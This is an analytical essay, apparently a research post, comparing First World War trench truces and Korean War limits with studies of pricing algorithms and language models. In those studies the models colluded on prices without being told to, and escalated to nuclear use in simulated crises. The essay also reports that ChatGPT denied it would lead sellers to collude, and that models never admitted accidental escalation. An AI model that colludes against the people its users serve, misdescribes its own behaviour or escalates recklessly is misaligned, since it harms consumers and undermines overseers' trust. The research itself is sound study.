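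A defender can also require more evidence before it responds. Suppose a sensor detects 60 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of peaceful periods. If the defender waits for two such sensors to agree, false alarms fall to one in 10,000 peaceful periods, while detection falls to 36 percent, still well above what the calculation requires for five-period wars. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, and two copies of the same software trained on the same data may make the same mistake at the same moment.

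## Tacit truces between armies

Between the major battles of the First World War, infantry on many parts of the Western Front avoided killing the men in the opposite trenches, against orders and mostly without an explicit agreement. Soldiers called this "live and let live". It is the main human case of armed opponents showing restraint like that of firms in tacit collusion.

The history comes mainly from the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) draws on diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions. According to a summary by the book's publisher, Pan Macmillan, soldiers spent 90 percent of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, which gave them choices they did not have in a large battle. Ashworth estimated that truces held about a quarter of the time.

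In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the trench chapter of his 1984 book, the political scientist Axelrod reads this history as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between battalions of about 1,000 men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each can shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod argues that shooting to kill is better in the short run whatever the enemy does, because a weakened enemy is less dangerous if headquarters later orders a major battle. But both battalions prefer mutual restraint to equal losses. Because they stayed opposite each other for long periods, each could make its restraint depend on the other's.

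### How the truces worked

Many truces began with meals. In November 1914, British and German troops fetched their rations at about the same time after dark, and that hour became quiet. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes neither side resumed when the weather improved. Mealtimes and storms were focal points in Schelling's sense, since both sides could recognise them without discussion. Once a quiet hour had lasted, the troops could extend it, and units in neighbouring sectors could copy it.

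In the first months, soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one sector they set aside eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers on both sides left alone any place marked with a flag. Commanders responded by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Open arrangements then became rare, but tacit ones were harder to suppress.

Soldiers who had orders to fire could still signal restraint by firing predictably. One British gun fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. A British colonel learned the German schedule so well that he knew where the next shell would land and at what minute. Headquarters took the firing for aggression, but the men opposite could see that nobody meant to hit them. The same number of shells fired at random times would not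 have reassured them.

The soldiers also showed that they could do more harm if they chose to. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery crews landed a few accurate shots where they did no harm. Trained pricing programs have no equivalent way to show what they could do, because a rival learns how they retaliate only by provoking them.

When one side broke a truce, the other often retaliated two or three times as heavily. A British officer wrote that his unit rarely used rifle grenades because the Germans fired back three for every one. If both sides had always replied at that rate, one grenade would have brought three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod thinks the exchanges usually died down because the side that had started them accepted the heavier reply, and because many shots missed.

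That works only if both sides agree on who started it. During one informal truce, a German salvo landed near British troops standing on their parapet. A Saxon soldier climbed up, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. The defender in the attribution models has to infer who was responsible, but here an enemy told the British, who had reason to believe him because his own unit had been standing in the open too.

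Axelrod has since accepted that simple reciprocity does badly when players misread each other. His memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), recommends leaving some apparent violations unpunished, but it also describes how an opponent can exploit this leniency. At a US–Soviet conference in 1988, he had an American and a Soviet security specialist play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a one-in-six chance that each move would come out wrong. The American cooperated in only three of nine rounds. As she had expected, her opponent attributed most of her defections to error.

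The memoir also cites Paul Huth's study of 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate threat. Defenders who matched their opponent's military preparations had a 33 percent higher probability of success than those who did less or more. This gives some support to reciprocity between states, though the defenders who chose to match may also have faced less determined opponents. It does not support the trench practice of replying three for one.

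Battalions changed places about every eight days, and each change could have ended a truce. Similarly, trained pricing programs mostly stopped colluding when researchers gave them new partners. The infantry avoided this problem because the outgoing unit explained the local understandings to the incoming one, so a truce could continue in a sector after the men who had started it left.

### How ordered raids ended them

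Commanders on both sides wanted constant aggression but could not easily tell whether a soldier was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land.

Raids removed this freedom. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to 200 men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the occupants. A battalion could not fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Afterwards the raided side did not know whether to expect more, and the raiders did not know when or how the enemy would retaliate. Headquarters also decided the size of the next raid, so the soldiers could no longer let the exchange die down. Axelrod adds that the deaths created a desire for revenge, which made peaceful relations harder to restore.

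According to Axelrod, the British command began the raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) point out in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that Ashworth blames the breakdown of the truces not only on raids but also on tunnelling under enemy trenches and tensions between front-line troops and the rest of their own army. Most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased.

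The truces depended on enemies observing each other well while commanders could not observe their own men. Military AI systems may reverse this. Their operators could inspect logs of what a system saw and did, and retrain it if it held fire when they wanted it to attack.

The commanders' payoffs also differed from their men's. The Allied command was fighting a war of attrition and expected Germany to run out of soldiers first, so it preferred equal losses to mutual restraint. In the notation of the first section, N was greater than C, which puts the threshold (D − C)/(D − N) above 1, so no discount factor can sustain cooperation. This order of payoffs is called Deadlock, and Gowa (1986), in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, mentions it as a possible description of some arms races. A system trained on that command's aims would have had no incentive to learn a truce, however heavily it weighted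 future payoffs.

### Did holding fire need a threat?

The statistician Gelman (2005), in *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science*, argues that the soldiers had no motive to fight, since shooting was risky whether or not the enemy was shooting. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) quotes his explanation that firing exposes a soldier as a target, and the enemy may shoot back at the place the shot came from. On this view, D is smaller than C, and the men would hold fire even at a discount factor of 0. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, concludes that the truces were simply a way to reduce immediate risk.

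If Gelman is right, the best-known case of tacit restraint in war has little to do with deterrence. But he offers no new historical evidence. He says in Good Authority that he has no special knowledge of the war and used the same secondary source as Axelrod, so the two differ over how to interpret Ashworth's material.

Some of that material fits both readings. In a passage Gowa quotes, Ashworth writes that the chance of survival fell as the volume of fire in both directions rose. This shows that mutual restraint was better than mutual shooting, which Axelrod and Gelman both accept, but not whether a battalion could have gained by shooting while the other held back. Gelman points out that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make soldiers fight, but they would also have had to do that to break a truce based on threats.

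Part of the disagreement concerns timing. If shooting is dangerous because the enemy shoots back, the enemy's response still deters it, but comes too quickly for the discount factor to matter. Pricing software that instantly matches a rival's price cut deters cuts in the same way. But return fire may also be self-defence. A soldier who shoots back to silence a sniper is protecting himself now, just as a petrol station that matches a price cut may only be trying to keep its customers.

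The clearest evidence of punishment involves weapons that soldiers could use from relative safety. One British soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the crowded supply road behind the German lines, but that if you stopped the enemy's rations, the enemy would stop yours. The remark about rifle grenades also gives retaliation as the reason for restraint. Northcott and Alexandrova, drawing on Ashworth, describe how infantry dealt with enemy artillery that was too far back to hit easily. The infantry persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, so that those men would press their artillery to stop. Shelling men who had not fired the guns could not silence the guns directly, so it makes sense only as a way of changing what the enemy did next.

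These are individual recollections, and nobody has counted how often soldiers gave retaliation as their reason for holding fire. Axelrod says in his memoir that he chose the trenches as an illustration and did not expect them to convince anyone. Still, Gelman's account seems too simple to explain the supply roads and the artillery, even if exposure alone kept many riflemen from firing.

The artillery is also the closer parallel to military AI. Gunners were less vulnerable to retaliation than the infantry and had less interest in the truces, so infantrymen gave the artillery's forward observers food and asked them not to start trouble. An unmanned system that can fire without risk to its operators is in much the same position. Gelman's explanation for restraint would not apply to it unless its designers made the loss of the machine itself matter, and retaliation would have to threaten something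 the designers valued.

Northcott and Alexandrova object more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of what needs explaining. It does not explain why truces occurred in some places and not others, when Ashworth finds that they occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, or why soldiers developed moral feelings about keeping a truce. In their view, the soldiers understood reciprocity perfectly well, and Ashworth's history explains their behaviour without the model. One soldier even wrote a short story in which British troops, ordered to raid, offer the Germans money and a dog for a volunteer prisoner. The two sides settle on a German corpse, which satisfies headquarters.

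The criticism matters even more for learning than for deterrence. Axelrod agrees that the soldiers' strategies came from thought as well as experience. The soldiers could guess that the enemy wanted hot food and understand why he was firing at a wall. The truces are therefore weak evidence that a program without that understanding would reach the same arrangement through trial and error.

### Unspoken limits in Korea

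In the Korean War (1950–1953), both sides limited where they fought and which weapons they used. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling lists these limits. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and did not use nuclear weapons. Its opponents did not bomb American bases in Japan or the vital port of Pusan, and attacked American ships only from shore. Schelling calls this restraint conscious and mutual, but acknowledges that the war was restrained only in a very broad sense.

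Most of these limits follow lines that both sides could recognise, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They resemble the limits Schelling expected tacit bargainers to find.

But as with the German petrol stations, we see only what the two sides did, so it is hard to know how far each held back because of the other. China and North Korea may have doubted that they could do much damage to bases in Japan, and American leaders had their own reasons to avoid a war with the Soviet Union.

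The war also shows how a tacit limit can fail. In 1950 American leaders disregarded Chinese warnings and sent their forces towards the Yalu, and China entered the war on a large scale. The river later worked as a limit on bombing, but in 1950 the two sides had no shared understanding of how close an American army could come to it.

### Combat that both sides kept secret

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes a different kind of cooperation in the same conflict. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over North Korea, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept it from the public. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides were killing each other's pilots. He argues that governments sometimes conceal an opponent's covert involvement as well as their own, because exposure would increase the pressure on them to escalate.

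The secrecy had a similar purpose to the harmless evening gun. In both cases the opponents could tell what was happening, while the people who might have demanded more violence could not. Proof would have made this concealment harder to keep up, so Soviet commanders kept their pilots away from the front line, where the Americans might have captured one. Raids had ended the trench truces by giving headquarters prisoners and bodies as evidence.

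This kind of collusion depends on each side understanding the other's politics. A trained system would have no reason to keep an opponent's secret unless its training included a public or a rival leadership that reacted to exposure. The secrecy also weakens democratic control, since voters cannot object to a war they do not know about.

### Small moves and some talking

The trench soldiers could test the limits of a truce with losses that neither army would notice. A stray grenade might kill several men, but the battalion survived, retaliated and could return to the truce the next day. Leaders in the Korean War could not experiment with nuclear weapons in this way. They had to work out in advance what would follow if they used one. A program that learns only from outcomes could learn those consequences safely only in a simulation.

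Both sides could also see most of the conduct that mattered. Soldiers in either trench could see when shells always landed in the same place, and governments knew whether bombs had fallen on their territory. Cyberattacks and electronic interference are harder to observe and attribute, so it would be harder for a military AI system to signal restraint by not using them.

The wish to survive was strongest where the people making the choices were themselves in danger, as the infantry were. Leaders in Korea were safer but had reason to fear a wider war. A program has only the payoffs its designers give it. If those payoffs reward damage to the enemy and give little weight to its own side's losses, the program will lack the incentive that made the truces possible.

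All of these cases involved more communication than the pricing experiments. Ashworth, again as quoted by Gowa, says that "unofficial negotiation among adversaries" determined what happened on the battlefields. In Korea, the governments exchanged warnings and spent two years negotiating an armistice. Even in the quieter trench truces, soldiers had to use words when their unit handed over its sector or when another unit's artillery had fired on the men opposite.

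## Language models as price setters and as leaders in nuclear crises

The soldiers in the trenches could guess what the enemy wanted and adjust their behaviour before anyone was hurt. Q-learning programs cannot do this, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can at least write out the same kind of reasoning. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. The documents probably include economics textbooks and histories of the cold war, so the model has been trained on descriptions of price wars and deterrence before it sets any prices.

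Researchers have had language models run competing firms in simulated markets and, in separate studies, lead nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models mostly kept prices high in the markets and mostly escalated in the crises. Before we use the pricing results to draw conclusions about deterrence, we need to know why the same kind of system would hold back from competing on price but escalate in a nuclear crisis.

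### A duopoly run by GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same two-firm market as Calvano and colleagues. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 periods, or less than two weeks at one price change an hour.

GPT-4 keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the researchers sent each copy a new prompt every period. The prompt gave the firm's goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and the firm's own sales and profits. It also included the notes the copy had written in the previous period. Each copy had to explain its reasoning, write new notes and choose a price. The researchers did not tell either copy the demand formula or that a computer was setting the other price, and the two copies could not exchange messages.

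Every prompt told the model to maximise long-run profit, but the researchers tried two endings to the opening paragraph. A cautious version asked the model to explore different strategies without undermining profitability. An exploratory version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

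Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.473 over the last 50 periods. With the exploratory prompt, the average price was 1.689, or 0.48 on the collusion index. The cautious prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The extra hint about sales does not explain the gap, because models with the cautious prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices usually increase sales.

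When a model with the cautious prompt competed against one with the exploratory prompt, the cautious one charged more and earned less. In a military setting, each government would write its own system's instructions. If the more aggressive instructions do better against a restrained opponent, both governments have a reason to write them.

Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79, or 0.70 on the collusion index.

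### Price wars in the models' notes

The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans they wrote, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from models with the cautious prompt.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They reset finished runs to an early period and replaced one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Erasing the old notes could have caused some of that rise, but prices fell by 0.038 when the replacement sentence was about undercutting instead. The content of the notes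 therefore influences prices, though the effect is small and few of the original notes mentioned price wars.

A model can expect a price war without being ready to cut its own price in response. Fish and colleagues therefore measured how closely each model's price followed its rival's previous price. With the cautious prompt, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower predicted a price about 0.01 lower in the next period, and about half of that reduction carried over to the period after. With the exploratory prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. The researchers see this as consistent with reward and punishment.

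A response this weak would not deter a price cut, however. If both firms charge 1.80, a firm that charges 1.70 for one period gains about 0.028. Given the average response with the cautious prompt, its rival's later price reductions would total about 0.02 and cost the firm about 0.011, so the cut would still be profitable. This calculation is rough because the averages come from ordinary price movements, and a model might react more strongly to a sudden, deep cut. Still, the models may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have fought. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the belief that a cut would start a price war can last as long as no model tests it.

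In theory, firms that care less about the future should collude less. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the exploratory prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but the average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as without the instruction. The models also became more likely to discuss price wars in their notes. This is consistent with the theory, because the instruction didn't specify how much better earlier profit was. The instruction fits any discount factor below 1, including the 0.95 at which Q-learning programs collude.

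Users also cannot find out how a model will behave simply by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

### Penalties work better than warnings

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found less collusion. With the cautious prompt, average prices were above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs but above the monopoly level in only one. With the exploratory prompt, prices averaged slightly below the competitive level.

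Garra then tried three ways to reduce prices, with seven runs for each prompt. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, deducted from profits, that grew when a firm kept its prices above the competitive level. The third was a new firm that set its price at random around the old competitive price.

| | Collusion index, cautious prompt | Collusion index, exploratory prompt |
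|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third firm | −0.37 | −0.57 |

A negative figure means that prices were below the competitive level. In the last row, that level is lower because of the extra competition.

The penalty lowered the index by 0.49, even though the models were not told about it and were shown only their reduced profits. So they were responding to payoffs, not just repeating training text about pricing. But the wording of the prompt mattered at least as much, since changing from the cautious to the exploratory prompt lowered the index by 0.74. Both figures are uncertain because each condition had only seven runs.

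Garra also found a stronger response to the rival's price with the exploratory prompt, where prices were lower. Fish and colleagues had found stronger responses where prices were higher, and took this link as a sign of collusion. If the link depends on the model, it is weak evidence that retaliation keeps prices high.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries were invented but loosely based on the cold-war superpowers. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army and a leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable.

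Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal stated what the country intended to do, but the action could differ. Both models moved simultaneously, and each learned afterwards what the other had done.

The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each a number for his analysis. Returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850, and strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

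The simulation also included accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the country that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at 450 or above on the scale. (One of the paper's tables gives the latter figure as 4 of 28, or 14 percent.) No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

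Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models, but the data show only that nuclear-level actions rarely made an opponent back down at once. To tell whether those actions had any effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated without a nuclear threat. The count also leaves out attacks that were deterred before they were launched.

Nuclear use was also less common than the 95 percent figure might suggest. A game with many turns gives the models many chances to use nuclear weapons at least once. The table of responses shows 28 actions at 450 or above, excluding those on the last turn of a game, which is about 4 percent of the roughly 650 choices the two sides made in total. Even if both sides had acted at that level on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11 percent.

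### What the scoring rewarded

The rules for winning help explain the difference from the pricing experiments. Each turn, the country that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A country won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the country with more territory at the end won.

One side's gain was therefore always the other's loss. Neither side gained territory if both held back or if both escalated equally. In the notation of the first section, C equals N, so the threshold (D − C)/(D − N) is 1, and no discount factor below 1 can sustain restraint. In the pricing duopoly, by contrast, the firms earned more from mutual restraint than from competition, so they stood to lose profit by starting a price war.

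A model playing only for territory therefore had no reason to keep the peace, however long the game lasted. Fighting damaged both sides' forces, but those losses affected the result only by affecting later fighting. The scoring also makes the lack of concessions less surprising, because a concession could only give territory away. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both are possible, but a player trying only to win would have behaved the same way.

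The models may have had goals besides territory. GPT-5.2 often wrote that it wanted both to hold its ground and to avoid nuclear war. A player with both aims values peace more than mutual escalation, which changes its incentives. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models, at least in games without a deadline.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario, and the other twelve had one after 12, 15 or 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

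Game theory gives one reason why a known end might matter. Suppose two players know that a repeated prisoner's dilemma ends after round 15. Nobody can punish a defection in round 15, so both players defect. Since they will defect in round 15 whatever happens in round 14, nobody can punish a defection in round 14 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate.

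This argument applies to 40 rounds as much as to 15, and even the games without a deadline had a known limit of 40 turns. In strict theory, both kinds of game should therefore have gone the same way. The argument also depends on the payoffs. In the first section's game of mutual distrust, peace is stable even in a single round, so a known end need not undermine restraint.

A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's behaviour is that, if the side with more territory at the deadline wins everything, a side that is behind on the last turn has nothing more to lose in the scoring. In a race for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was ahead by almost four points on turn 11 of 12 and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's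 cities and won.

However, half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, so last-minute desperation cannot explain everything. The scenarios also differed in other ways. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but said that the models had to consider all options when their country's survival was at stake. Payne accepts that his design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

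Still, GPT-5.2 was the only model that became much more aggressive in the more alarming scenarios. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's hardly changed. Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war, though it reached that level twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once.

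The result is a warning for anyone testing a military system, even if its cause is unclear. A system could show restraint in many open-ended exercises and then behave very differently when an ultimatum is about to expire.

### Restraint between two copies of GPT-5.2

One game looked much like a tacit truce. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory but ended only about half a point behind.

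The crisis game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself is the closest match to the pricing experiments, since Fish and colleagues had copies of the same model compete on price. GPT-5.2 showed restraint against itself in both settings. The difference between peaceful markets and violent crises is therefore partly due to which models played and which opponents they faced, although a single crisis game is very little evidence.

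The two copies were probably not deterring each other, because GPT-5.2's restraint did not seem to depend on what its opponent did. It also held back against opponents that were attacking it, which is why it lost every open-ended game against another model. Frick's fastest pricing programs similarly charged high prices even when a rival undercut them. Two systems that behave this way can stay at peace with each other, but both are vulnerable to other opponents.

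The other games between copies went differently. Claude's lasted seven turns. One copy, almost four points behind by turn 5, escalated much further than the other and won. Gemini's lasted nine turns, with a nuclear-level action on the first. Payne thinks Claude's game shows how credible threats can speed up a conflict, because each copy believed the other's threats and escalated anyway. But the three games are hard to compare because their scenarios differed. Claude's set a rising power against a declining one, GPT-5.2's was a test of alliance leadership, and Gemini's had a deadline.

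### Signals and accidents

Unlike the pricing experiments, these games let the models announce their intentions and make conditional threats, so the games do not test silent coordination. Of 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), only 27 percent were followed by de-escalation on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285, and in open-ended games it often failed to carry them out.

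Claude used its signals more skilfully. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of force, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it exceeded them at both low and high levels.

Talk did little to restrain the models, as one would expect when one side can gain only at the other's expense. Neither side then has a reason to send honest information that would help its opponent. Firms that would both profit from higher prices can have a reason to share such information. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude.

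Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompts suggested doing so. Opponents generally took the accidents as deliberate. The Saxon soldier who apologised for a stray salvo had wanted the truce to continue, and the British had reason to think so. In Payne's games, a country that admitted an accident might have looked weak, and its enemy had little reason to believe the admission.

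### How stable the answers are

With only 21 games, it is hard to tell a model's usual behaviour from chance. Each pair of models played six times, across different scenarios and roles. Newer models have since replaced all three. The best evidence on how much language models' choices vary comes from a study with far more questions but no opponent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

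A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2, the only model that also appeared in *AI Arms and Influence*, was at 47 percent, and its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options on 21 percent of the questions.

If a model gave its usual answer to every question 85 percent of the time, five answers in a row would agree about 44 percent of the time, which is close to the 43 percent figure. Over 40 turns, such a model would make about six unusual choices. An unusual price in a market reduces profit slightly, but in a crisis the opponent may mistake an unusual move for an attack, with the same consequences as any other false alarm.

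The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of their answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The low rate of use does not necessarily conflict with Payne's results, because the benchmark asked single questions, while Payne's models played whole games. No model in the benchmark was losing territory to an opponent who had just escalated, or had to face the consequences of its last choice.

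The benchmark's wording also affected the models' choices. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible made GPT-5.2 choose nuclear options 4 percentage points more often. The largest increase for any model was 8 points. Changing the country they advised had a greater effect. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

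The survival sentence had only a small effect on GPT-5.2, which suggests that alarming language alone did not transform its behavior in Payne's games. The deadlines, or losing over several turns, probably mattered more. But this evidence is indirect, because the benchmark used different scenarios.

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as a sign that such instability is not new.

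### Payoffs, prompts or training text

At least three differences could explain why language models held back in markets but escalated in crises: the payoffs, the prompts, and the kinds of writing about business and war that the models had learned from.

The difference in payoffs is the strongest candidate explanation. High prices benefited both firms, while peace gave neither country an advantage in the scoring. Garra's penalty shows that models can respond to a change in payoffs even when nobody explains it to them. But payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because the three models in Payne's games behaved very differently under the same scoring.

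Prompts matter too, since a few lines were enough to move prices from well above the competitive level to slightly below it. Payne considers the objection that the models behaved as they did because of his cold-war setting. He replies that they responded to the same setting in different ways, and that each kept its own style whichever country it led. This shows that the setting did not determine their behaviour, but it could still have made all three more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

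The influence of training is the hardest to measure. Fish and colleagues do not know what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars, and say that published antitrust cases might even teach models to collude. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, while cold-war writing about usable tactical weapons may have had the opposite effect. Neither idea can be tested without access to the training process.

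Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The strategic situation was the same, so the difference probably came from what the models had learned in each language. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) recorded almost 32,000 decisions by models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who defected, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt their results. Payne sees similar tendencies in his crisis games, which is indirect evidence that some of a model's behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

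### An experiment that would separate them

A matched experiment would keep the models the same and change one thing at a time. Half of the games could use the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The other half could use a zero-sum game in which both players get 0 if they make the same choice, and a player who defects alone takes 1 point from the other.

The researchers could then describe each game as competition between shops, as a conflict between armies, or with no story. Some games would end after exactly 20 rounds. Others would have a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, so they would also last 20 rounds on average but have no known last round. In theory, patient players can sustain cooperation only in the prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end, whatever the story.

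If the models followed that pattern, payoffs and deadlines would explain most of the difference between the markets and the crises. If they cooperated as shops but fought as armies for the same points, the story and what they had learned about such stories in training would explain it. Changing the instructions in each version would show how far a government could control the result. Running each combination 21 times, as in the main pricing experiment, would take 252 games. That is affordable, since Garra's whole project cost about $100 in computing.

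The experiment should also pair different models, because opposing armies are unlikely to use copies of the same one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines such pairings in markets.

Cooperation alone would not show that the models were deterring each other. Researchers could test for deterrence by stopping a game after several peaceful rounds, forcing one side to defect once, and letting both continue. They would need to repeat this many times from the same point, with and without the forced defection, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The comparison would show whether the other side retaliated and whether the defector ended up worse off. Researchers could then instruct another model to exploit the opponent over several rounds, to see whether it finds the kind of planned deviation that defeated most of the Q-learning programs.

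## When an attack can destroy the power to retaliate

Forcing one side to defect can test deterrence only if the other side can still respond. In the pricing experiments, the other algorithm could always respond, but a successful first strike on an opponent's missiles, airfields or command centres may leave it unable to retaliate.

The grim-trigger condition can allow for this with one more quantity, s, the probability that retaliation survives the attack. Let c be what peace is worth to the attacker per period, and d its payoff in the period when it attacks. In each later period it gets p if it has to fight a war and w if its rival is disarmed. Peace for ever is worth c/(1 − δ), while an attack is worth

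d + δ[sp + (1 − s)w]/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as attacking if

s ≥ (d(1 − δ) + δw − c) / (δ(w − p)).

Suppose that c is 3, d and w are both 5, and p is −10. At δ = 0.95, peace is worth 60. An attack is worth 100 if the rival can never respond, and −185 if it certainly will. An attack without retaliation is therefore worth 40 more than peace, and certain retaliation reduces the value of an attack by 285. A 40/285 chance of retaliation, or about 0.14, is enough to deter the attacker.

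One chance in seven seems a low threshold only because this war is so terrible. The next table gives the lowest s that deters an attack for three kinds of retaliation.

| Discount factor | Endless severe war (p = −10) | Endless mild war (p = 1) | Severe war for five periods, then peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

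However patient the attacker is, deterrence still requires some of the other side's forces to survive the attack. A more patient attacker cares more about both the war it risks and the victory it may win, so in the first column the required s stops falling at about 0.13.

In the last column, patience makes deterrence harder. The retaliation there is a short punishment followed by a return to cooperation, much like what the Q-learning programs learned. A patient attacker can accept five periods of war for the chance of a permanent victory. Returning to cooperation so soon helps two systems recover from an accident, but it is a weak deterrent to an attack that might win permanently.

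All of this assumes that victory is worth more than peace. If occupying or policing a defeated country brought the attacker only 2 per period, it would have no reason to attack at any δ above two-thirds, even if the victim could never hit back.

### Driving a rival out of the market

A firm that deviates from a collusive price can also remove its rival. In predatory pricing, it charges so little that its competitor leaves the market, and then raises its price as a monopolist. Calvano and colleagues' programs could not learn this, because losses never drove a firm out of their market.

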